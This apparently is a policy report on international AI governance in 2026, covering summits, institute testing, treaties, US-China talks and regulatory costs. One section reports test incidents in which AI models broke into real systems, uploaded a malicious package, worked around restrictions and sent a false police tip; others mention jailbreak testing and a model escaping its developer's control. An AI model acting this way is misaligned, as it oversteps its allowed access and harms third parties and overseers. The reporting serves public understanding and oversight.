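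| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force, with reviews by its members | Threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A method for assessing a system's effect on rights | Common standards, once in force |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No power to negotiate | Civilian AI in general | A first meeting, in July 2026 | Shared information |
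| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, without the United States or the EU | A treaty that needs three ratifications; a council that can take decisions | Civilian AI, especially unequal access to it | The founding agreement | Shared information, with common standards as an aim |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | A British proposal | Loss of control and misuse | Four draft principles | Incident warnings and common standards, if adopted |

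### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to keep assessing the risks of their models, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more open, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. The promises were voluntary, but they encouraged more developers to publish safety policies, which outsiders can now compare.

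The next two hosts had other priorities. France devoted much of its AI Action Summit, in February 2025, to investment and public benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but it committed them only to voluntary steps.

The summits paid less attention to catastrophe as AI models became more capable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states cooperated more closely as risk rose. But each host sets the agenda, and four meetings are too few to show whether governments in general lost interest or two hosts had other priorities.

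### How institutes test a model together

Several governments have set up public institutes to test AI models, and in 2024 ten of these bodies formed a network. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. One of their joint tests, led by Singapore's institute, shows how the work is done:

1. The institutes choose a question and a model. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and chose two models with published weights, which they could run without the developers' permission.
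2. They agree on a common set of requests. These covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime, invasion of privacy and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
3. They translate the requests and adapt them to local circumstances. The test used more than 6,000 translated requests and covered ten languages, among them Swahili, Farsi and Telugu.
4. They put the requests to each model under the same settings. An earlier joint test had shown that small differences in set-up can change the results.
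5. A separate AI model grades the answers, and people who speak the language check its grades.
6. The institutes compare their results and publish what they learned about the models and about the method.

The human check matters because an AI grader can miss more harmful answers in one language than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests in both English and Swahili, but the AI grader recognises all of them in English and only half in Swahili. The model would then seem twice as safe in Swahili. The institutes found that both the AI grader's reliability and the strength of the safeguards varied by language.

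Governments would have to settle such problems before they could accept each other's safety certificates, so the tests are useful preparation for closer cooperation. A later joint exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

Fewer institutes have worked together on the most dangerous abilities. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including for biological and cyber abilities. They could do so only because the companies gave them access. Keeping the group small makes sense, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information. But most governments then have to take the results on trust.

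### A treaty with many signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must ensure that people develop and use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

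The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a three-month wait, according to the reference article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states.

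Even once in force, the convention might do little about frontier models. It covers public bodies and companies working for them, but lets each state decide how to handle other private uses of AI. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell expects this flexibility and the convention's exemption for national security to limit its effect.

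The convention is legally stronger than any summit declaration, but its obligations are weakest where AI may be most dangerous. It would clearly cover a welfare office that used a biased algorithm to refuse benefits. If a company trained a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the company's duties would depend on how its own government had chosen to apply the treaty. An intelligence agency with the same model could probably rely on the exemption.

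### A UN forum that cannot negotiate

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership and the least power. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a yearly two-day meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange experience and discuss evidence but do not negotiate. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

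The forum gives a say to countries that have little other influence over AI. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. An AI-made epidemic would harm these countries too, but they can do little to reduce that risk by regulating their own developers.

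Camelli and de Mooij want the dialogue to produce a "roadmap" that governments could negotiate and carry out. It would include a common framework for testing frontier models and templates for recognising other countries' checks. That would take the UN from sharing information to much closer cooperation. But the dialogue is not allowed to negotiate, so it cannot adopt the roadmap itself. Governments would have to widen its mandate or hold the negotiations elsewhere.

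### The new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The first members included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and 10 African countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

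Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out how the organisation will work. It will deal only with civilian AI. Its aims include spreading access to the technology, addressing its risks and aligning members' rules and technical standards. A council of all members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting or punishing members, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

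The council can meet when two thirds of its members are present. With 38 members, that would be 26, and if all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision, fewer than half of the membership. Magliveras points out that the early council could be tiny, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. If two of three members met and one abstained, the other could decide alone. The low ratification threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but decisions taken this way would carry little weight with the countries that joined later.

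Experts disagree about what the organisation is for. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that it will help China make its state-centred approach to AI seem normal. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it mainly groups together projects China already runs with individual countries. China has promised training for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system.

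Blablová's reading fits the present evidence better, because those promises are more specific than anything the organisation has announced on safety. She also suggests that WAICO could reduce risk through stricter safety testing. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones, so such testing could matter a great deal if WAICO's members come to rely on those models.

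### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The latest of the six proposals is the only one mainly about loss of control. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and in September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he called Britain an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China.

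On 30 November he gave more detail. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), summarises the proposed Manchester Compact in four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

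The G20 is a promising place to discuss these principles because the United States and China belong to it. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group has no inspectors. Britain has so far offered other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute and said the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

The first principle would be by far the hardest to turn into a rule. On the same day, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If states bound themselves to build only systems that people could reliably control, they might have to stop developing some systems until safety methods improved. Every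 government could sign a looser promise to keep humans in control without changing what it does.

Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids burdening British developers with rules their foreign rivals do not face, but it also means Britain is asking other states to accept principles it has not yet written into its own law.

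### Do the gravest risks get the strongest cooperation?

The six arrangements in the table tend to bind states least on the gravest risks, loss of control and mass harm. The Council of Europe convention has the most detailed legal duties, but they mainly concern governments' own use of AI. Catastrophic risks have been left to summit declarations, tests that depend on companies' consent and a compact that does not yet exist.

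The EU is an exception because its AI Act is binding in 27 countries, sets special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and lets the European Commission fine their providers. But these states agreed to make laws together long before frontier AI existed, so the Act is poor evidence that danger can bring rivals together. The largest frontier developers are also based elsewhere, although the Act applies to models they sell in Europe.

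The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, maps existing initiatives by function in *Global Governance of AI*. The functions include setting red lines, writing safety standards, sharing benefits, responding to emergencies and ensuring that states comply. The map lists no initiative for emergency response or compliance, the two functions that would be most needed if AI posed a grave danger.

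It is an undated web page that describes the UN's scientific panel as "forthcoming", so it probably predates most of the events of 2026. Some of those events have begun to fill the gap in emergency response. The United States and China have worked on a channel for alerting each other, and the Manchester Compact would have developers report incidents quickly. But after a warning, someone must still decide which systems to shut down, who has the authority to do it and how to deal with copies in other countries. None of the arrangements in the table settles those questions, so the finding still largely holds.

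The map may overstate the danger because it covers only AI initiatives. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks would apply whatever tool the attacker had used. Banking regulators and national cybersecurity teams also have ways to contact their counterparts abroad. Older institutions help least with loss of control, since none is responsible for stopping an AI system that is running in several countries at once.

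Companies' own plans have a similar gap. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models before release and withholding those without adequate safeguards. They contain much less about what companies, governments and other organisations should do together when prevention fails. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

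Mengesha explains this as another public-goods problem, because a company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost itself. Publishing exactly what it would do also reduces its freedom to choose a response.

Mengesha proposes a register run by a public authority. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

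If a model's weights were stolen, the developer might plan on cloud companies shutting down any servers running the stolen copy. The cloud companies might plan to wait for a government order, and the government might plan to wait until the developer had confirmed the theft and traced the copies. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave the model running for days. Comparing the plans in advance would expose the problem with little effort. Doing this internationally would be harder, because governments would have to reveal some of their weaknesses to rivals.

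### Three obstacles to closer cooperation

The most important obstacle Chatham House identifies is rivalry between the United States and China. In its view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

Both points are too strong. Regulating American companies would not protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese model, so the United States could still gain from an agreement that restrained both countries. The economist Alicia García Herrero notes in CEIAS's discussion that several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Inspectors could test those models without seeing any secrets. The objection is stronger for training methods and unreleased models, which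 an agreement on limits would have to cover.

Rivalry also affects other countries. Chatham House finds that many of them care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it, because they depend on American or Chinese technology. The rapid growth of WAICO, which mainly offers access, supports this finding. Its growth also suggests that safety agreements could be made more attractive by giving computing power or models to members that follow common rules.

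International institutions are a second obstacle. The UN cannot override its members, and when an agreement needs everyone's consent, states tend to settle on the least demanding terms. Cuts to the UN's budget make it harder to hire people who understand the technology. The United States has also left several international bodies. As Chatham House points out, these institutions cannot impose limits on unwilling states, which is a reason to design agreements that states want to keep, like those described in the models of self-enforcing treaties.

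Governments know much less about frontier AI than the companies that build it. Chatham House notes that most agencies cannot test the leading models independently or force developers to disclose their training data and safety results. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years. Major AI companies spend more than that in a week, according to Chatham House. Britain has since added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting public services. More money will help with staff and computers, but it does not give the government a legal right to see unreleased models.

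This obstacle makes the other two worse. A government that does not know what its own companies have built cannot reliably promise anyone else anything about them. National laws that give testing institutes access may therefore have to come before verified international limits, which is a reason for Britain not to delay its own law too long.

### The case for starting with loose arrangements

Many negotiators of the Council of Europe convention thought a weaker treaty was worth having. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and several EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few countries would adopt. They gave up little, since the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility, especially over duties for private companies.

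General principles also last longer than detailed rules when a technology changes quickly. A treaty that regulated the chatbots of 2023 in detail might barely apply to the AI agents of 2026. Hoxtell considers the convention's adaptability one of its strengths. But campaign groups warned during the talks that a text without enforceable rights could become a mere declaration.

Mengesha adds that openness may improve coordination considerably even without legal duties. In an emergency, people act partly on what they expect others to do, so knowing the other side's plan is useful even if nobody can enforce it. The register would still need some incentive for honesty, since it is easy to write a plan without meaning to follow it. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they broke their promises.

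The history of other technologies gives this view some support, since existing guidelines helped governments agree quickly after Chernobyl. The experiments with uncertain thresholds are a reason for caution, because many players took only the cheapest precautions.

Loose arrangements are therefore most useful when they produce something a tighter agreement would need. The institutes' joint tests do this, unlike a summit declaration that only repeats earlier principles, because states cannot enforce a common safety standard without a reliable way to measure whether systems meet it. G20 leaders could make the Manchester Compact useful in the same way by agreeing on a single format for incident reports and a named office in each country to receive them, even if reporting remained voluntary.

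## Two cases from 2026: break-ins by AI models and weaknesses in encryption

Over the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. In December, two companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other, the EU prepared investigations, and the American government briefed Britain about the encryption weaknesses. Most other countries learned only what the companies chose to publish.

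### What the companies disclosed

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards the models need. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four occasions on which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during such tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

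Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration error. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A company can correct a faulty test set-up by itself, but if models from many developers tend to be this reckless, every country that builds them needs to know.

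Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In the case that the UN's scientific panel examined, OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems. In June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Even so, an American company's model had entered a foreign government's computers during a test, so the risk had crossed a border.

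Companies were sometimes slow to notice what their models had done. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

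### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, before these disclosures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The two governments had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency.

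The subject came up again on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi Jinping's state visit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said they had taken place within regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). The talks also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

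At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The announcements differed slightly on timing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as promising the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text as promising it "in" November.

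On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agenda did not include those topics.

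Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the official Chinese account. According to that account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

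Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in launching any major operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Eight days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

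The military agreement may be the most demanding result of the talks, because it limits what each country may do. But an officer who spends five seconds approving targets chosen by a machine is also "involved", and the other country cannot check whether even that happened. The agreement also has a precedent from before the break-ins, since Xi and Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

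By China's count, the dialogue met at least once, in September. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November or the two governments treated the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Neither government has published any decision by the dialogue. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account of it settled those questions.

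### Which incidents would trigger a warning

The choice of threshold makes a large difference, as three of the known incidents illustrate:

| Rule for alerting the other government | OpenAI's model in the Australian service | Claude's malicious software package | Claude's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to national security | Probably no alert | Alert only if the package reached important systems | No alert |
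| Harm that could reach the other country | No alert | Alert, since the repository was public | No alert |
| Any unintended action outside the test | Alert | Alert | Alert |

A national security threshold, like the one proposed in September, might not have produced any alerts about these incidents. A rule covering every unintended action would have produced many, and a rival could have learned something about a company's models from each one. Australia would have received no warning under any of these rules, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

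The channel could still help in a crisis. Suppose a Chinese bank finds an American AI model inside its network. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack, a danger that Christopher LaRoche raises in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reports. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, so the sender would need to provide evidence the other side could check, such as the company's records of the test. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. These might help each side learn what evidence the other would accept.

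A warning between governments also has to start with a company. The developer must notice that its model has left the test and tell its own government, whose officials must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report. If the first step takes two months, as it did in Philadelphia, a direct line between governments will save very little time. Rules that require companies to monitor their tests and report incidents quickly to their own governments may therefore matter at least as much as the direct line.

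### Europe's investigations

The European Commission responded under its own law. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion.

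Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act does not cover the companies' tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the EU can act against a dangerous model once it is on sale, but not if the model escapes from a test before then. Other countries' laws may have the same gap.

The EU did not need American consent, so its response was easier to start than a joint one, but the Commission has little power over a developer that sells nothing in Europe. The investigations could help other governments if the Commission published what it learned about how the break-ins happened, since the companies have supplied most of the public evidence so far.

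### The lattice results and the secret weaknesses

Today's widely used encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. Large quantum computers could solve some of these problems quickly, so in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published post-quantum standards designed to resist them. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

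On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Such a running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size *n* = 1,000, typical formulas give

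*n*³ = 10⁹, *n*^(log₂ *n*) ≈ 10³⁰ and 2*ⁿ* ≈ 10³⁰¹ steps.

An algorithm of the middle kind can be a major theoretical advance and still be too slow to use. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its initial assessment that the new attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

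Anthropic released these results with proofs that a computer can check step by step, so cryptographers in Beijing or Brasília can verify them without trusting Anthropic, the panel or the American government.

A separate set of findings concerns encryption already in use, and nobody outside a small circle can check it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The information had spread very unevenly:

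| Who | What they received |
|---|---|
| The US government | News of the findings from the companies, before anyone else |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | A briefing from the United States, after which it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | A call from the National Security Agency on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum standards |
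| Other governments and the public | A statement that weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards |

Other governments may have received private briefings. The companies also moved up their own switch to the new standards, to the first half of 2027.

### Secrecy as protection and as exclusion

Computer security researchers often keep a flaw secret until those responsible have had time to fix it. This usually works well when one company can send a fix to all its customers. Weak encryption is harder to deal with because banks, hospitals and ministries all over the world have to replace it in their own systems. A method for breaking it would help attackers at once, while replacing it takes years. Keeping the method secret can therefore be part of a joint response.

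Secrecy is also a weakest-link good, because a single leak ends it for everyone. If OpenAI had published its method, Anthropic's silence would have achieved little, so it mattered that the two rivals agreed to withhold their methods together. For the same reason, only a limited number of governments can safely know. Suppose each government that knows the method has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it within six months. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with two governments, 60% with 30, and more than 99% with 190.

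Secrecy probably cannot last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other developers with similar models could find them too. Amodei estimates that Chinese models could reach a similar level within about a year, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, in its 2025 guidance, gave organisations until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum encryption. Even partial information can help attackers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. This reassured banks, but it also shortened the list of algorithms an attacker would need to study.

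This leaves excluded countries vulnerable for longer. For example, a government with 10,000 computer systems might be able to move 2,000 a year to new encryption. If 1,500 of its systems use a weak algorithm and it knows which ones, it can move them all in nine months. If it doesn't know, and moves systems in no particular order, it will have fixed only about 225 of the 1,500 by then. The public statement is valuable because it makes the urgency clear and identifies the standards that are still safe, but it doesn't show which systems to fix first.

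Intelligence agencies can also use a weakness in encryption to read other countries' messages, including messages they recorded years ago. A government left out of the briefing has reason to suspect that the governments that were briefed are doing so, even if they are not. This suspicion is a particular problem between the United States and China. It is not publicly known whether Washington used the new incident channel to tell Beijing about the weakness, or whether the two governments would regard such a discovery as an incident.

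Governments could tell every state which kinds of system to replace first while sharing the attack method only with the few people who need to test it. The warning would still help an attacker a little, so the case for it depends on how soon others are likely to rediscover the weaknesses. If rediscovery is probably only months away, warning everyone early does little extra harm and gives many more countries time to prepare.

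### Did danger bring governments closer?

The two countries agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety, and Anthropic's first disclosure came later, eight weeks before the September agreement. The break-ins therefore cannot have started the process, but they may have affected what it produced. In September the governments added a channel for the kind of event that companies had been reporting all summer. However, hotlines are common between rivals, and at the same summit the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

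Even if the break-ins helped, the incident channel might have been set up without them. Suppose the chance of a channel by autumn was 50% without the break-ins and 75% with them. Then two thirds of the channels set up after such break-ins would have been set up anyway, leaving only a one-in-three chance that the break-ins made the difference here. These numbers are invented, and no one can measure the real ones from a single agreement.

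Trade is another possible explanation. Economic officials negotiated the channel, and both governments wanted successful summits at which to discuss tariffs. Agreeing to warn each other was an easy way to add to the list of results. Domestic politics may also have played a part. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the May summit argues that Trump wanted visible achievements before the November midterm elections, while Xi had longer-term aims. That could explain the timing in September, but not the agreement on military AI, which came after the elections.

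Danger and politics are hard to separate here. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the September agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. The break-ins and the companies' own proposals for pacing probably contributed to those calls. Danger could therefore have influenced the governments through public pressure, even if neither leader changed his mind about the risk.

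Rivalry also grew while the talks continued. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. The United States had just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The two countries cooperated more on warnings while competing harder over the technology.

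The encryption findings are too recent to show much, but the response so far has followed existing alliances. The United States briefed Britain, with which it has shared intelligence since the Second World War, no more than a few days after urging the operators of its own networks to hurry, and possibly before. That relationship, like the guidelines that preceded Chernobyl, was in place before the emergency. Britain set out its Manchester Compact in the same week, but the plan dated from September, so the findings cannot explain its origin.

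Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also decide whether to continue their tariff truce. If the trade talks go well and the incident channel gets staff and a threshold, it will remain unclear whether the two leaders were moved by concern about trade or about the danger itself. Completing the channel even after the trade talks had failed would be stronger evidence that they fear the danger.

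## What closer cooperation costs, and what fragmentation costs

Closer cooperation on AI through common limits and licences can raise companies' expenses, delay useful products and keep some of them off the market. Fragmentation, in which many separate and partly conflicting rules or institutions govern the same thing, also raises expenses, because a company that sells in 20 countries may have to satisfy 20 regulators.

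A common rule reduces the cost of fragmentation, but it increases the cost of restriction if it is stricter than the national rules it replaces. Governments that want proportionate rules therefore need to estimate both costs.

### What conflicting rules cost

There is no good estimate of what differing AI rules cost the world economy. The nearest evidence concerns data rules, which determine whether companies may send information such as customer records abroad. In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) estimated the effects of these rules in three steps. They asked companies how the rules affected their costs and sales, and received 85 full responses from 32 economies. They used trade statistics to estimate how much stricter digital rules reduce exports. They then put both results into a model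 of the world economy:

| What governments do | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All drop their rules on data flows | Down just over 2% | Down nearly 1% |
| All allow data to flow with safeguards | Up 3.6% | Up 1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict data flows to each other | Down 1.76% | Down 0.94% |
| All restrict data flows to every other country | Down 8.45% | Down 4.53% |

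The 0.94% figure comes from the detailed results on the OECD's website, although the study's summary puts the loss at more than 1%. A 0.94% loss is $940 billion a year for every $100 trillion of world output.

Having no rules costs about as much as splitting into blocs, because people buy less from foreign companies they do not trust with their data. The results therefore favour common safeguards over both conflicting rules and none. But the estimate of trust is weak because it relies on the 85 companies' expectation that safeguards would raise sales by about 13%, and roughly a third of them said they did not know. The OECD/WTO study also says it does not offer a precise measurement.

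Rules on AI could cost more or less than this. Data rules affect almost every company that trades across borders, while safety tests for frontier models apply directly to only a few developers. But a country that shuts out a leading model denies it to all its companies at once. The WTO has projected that AI could raise world GDP by 12–13% by 2040, according to CADE's *WTO report notes AI's potential benefit to trade if divides are addressed*. If conflicting rules prevented a tenth of that gain, the loss would be somewhat larger than the estimated loss from splitting data flows into blocs, but the tenth is a guess and nobody has measured the real share.

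### What the rules themselves cost

Most of the evidence on restriction comes from the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market. A foreign developer can follow the European rules everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta kept one of its advanced models out of the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

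The best-known estimate of the cost of the EU's AI Act is wrong. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release by Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation, also claimed that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. His figures came from a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, CEPS (2021) objected that he had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending. It should apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were about 10% of the total, and in full only to companies that had none of the required safeguards. The first correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion.

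Later writers have repeated these numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives 17% and a cost of up to €400,000 per system. CEPS thinks Mueller got the €400,000 by adding the highest cost of setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. A small company with no such system might face that bill, but it would not pay the set-up cost again for its next product.

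The European Commission seems to have made the opposite error and underestimated costs. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission's original assessment put the maximum cost to a company at €10,000, and that the Commission has since admitted that several of its estimates may have been too low. In November 2025 it proposed amendments that it expected to save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. A light duty on many companies can therefore cost more in total than strict duties on a few, and this one did little to prevent a catastrophe.

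The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Companies have not yet had to meet the most expensive duties, so nobody can check the cost forecasts against what companies spend.

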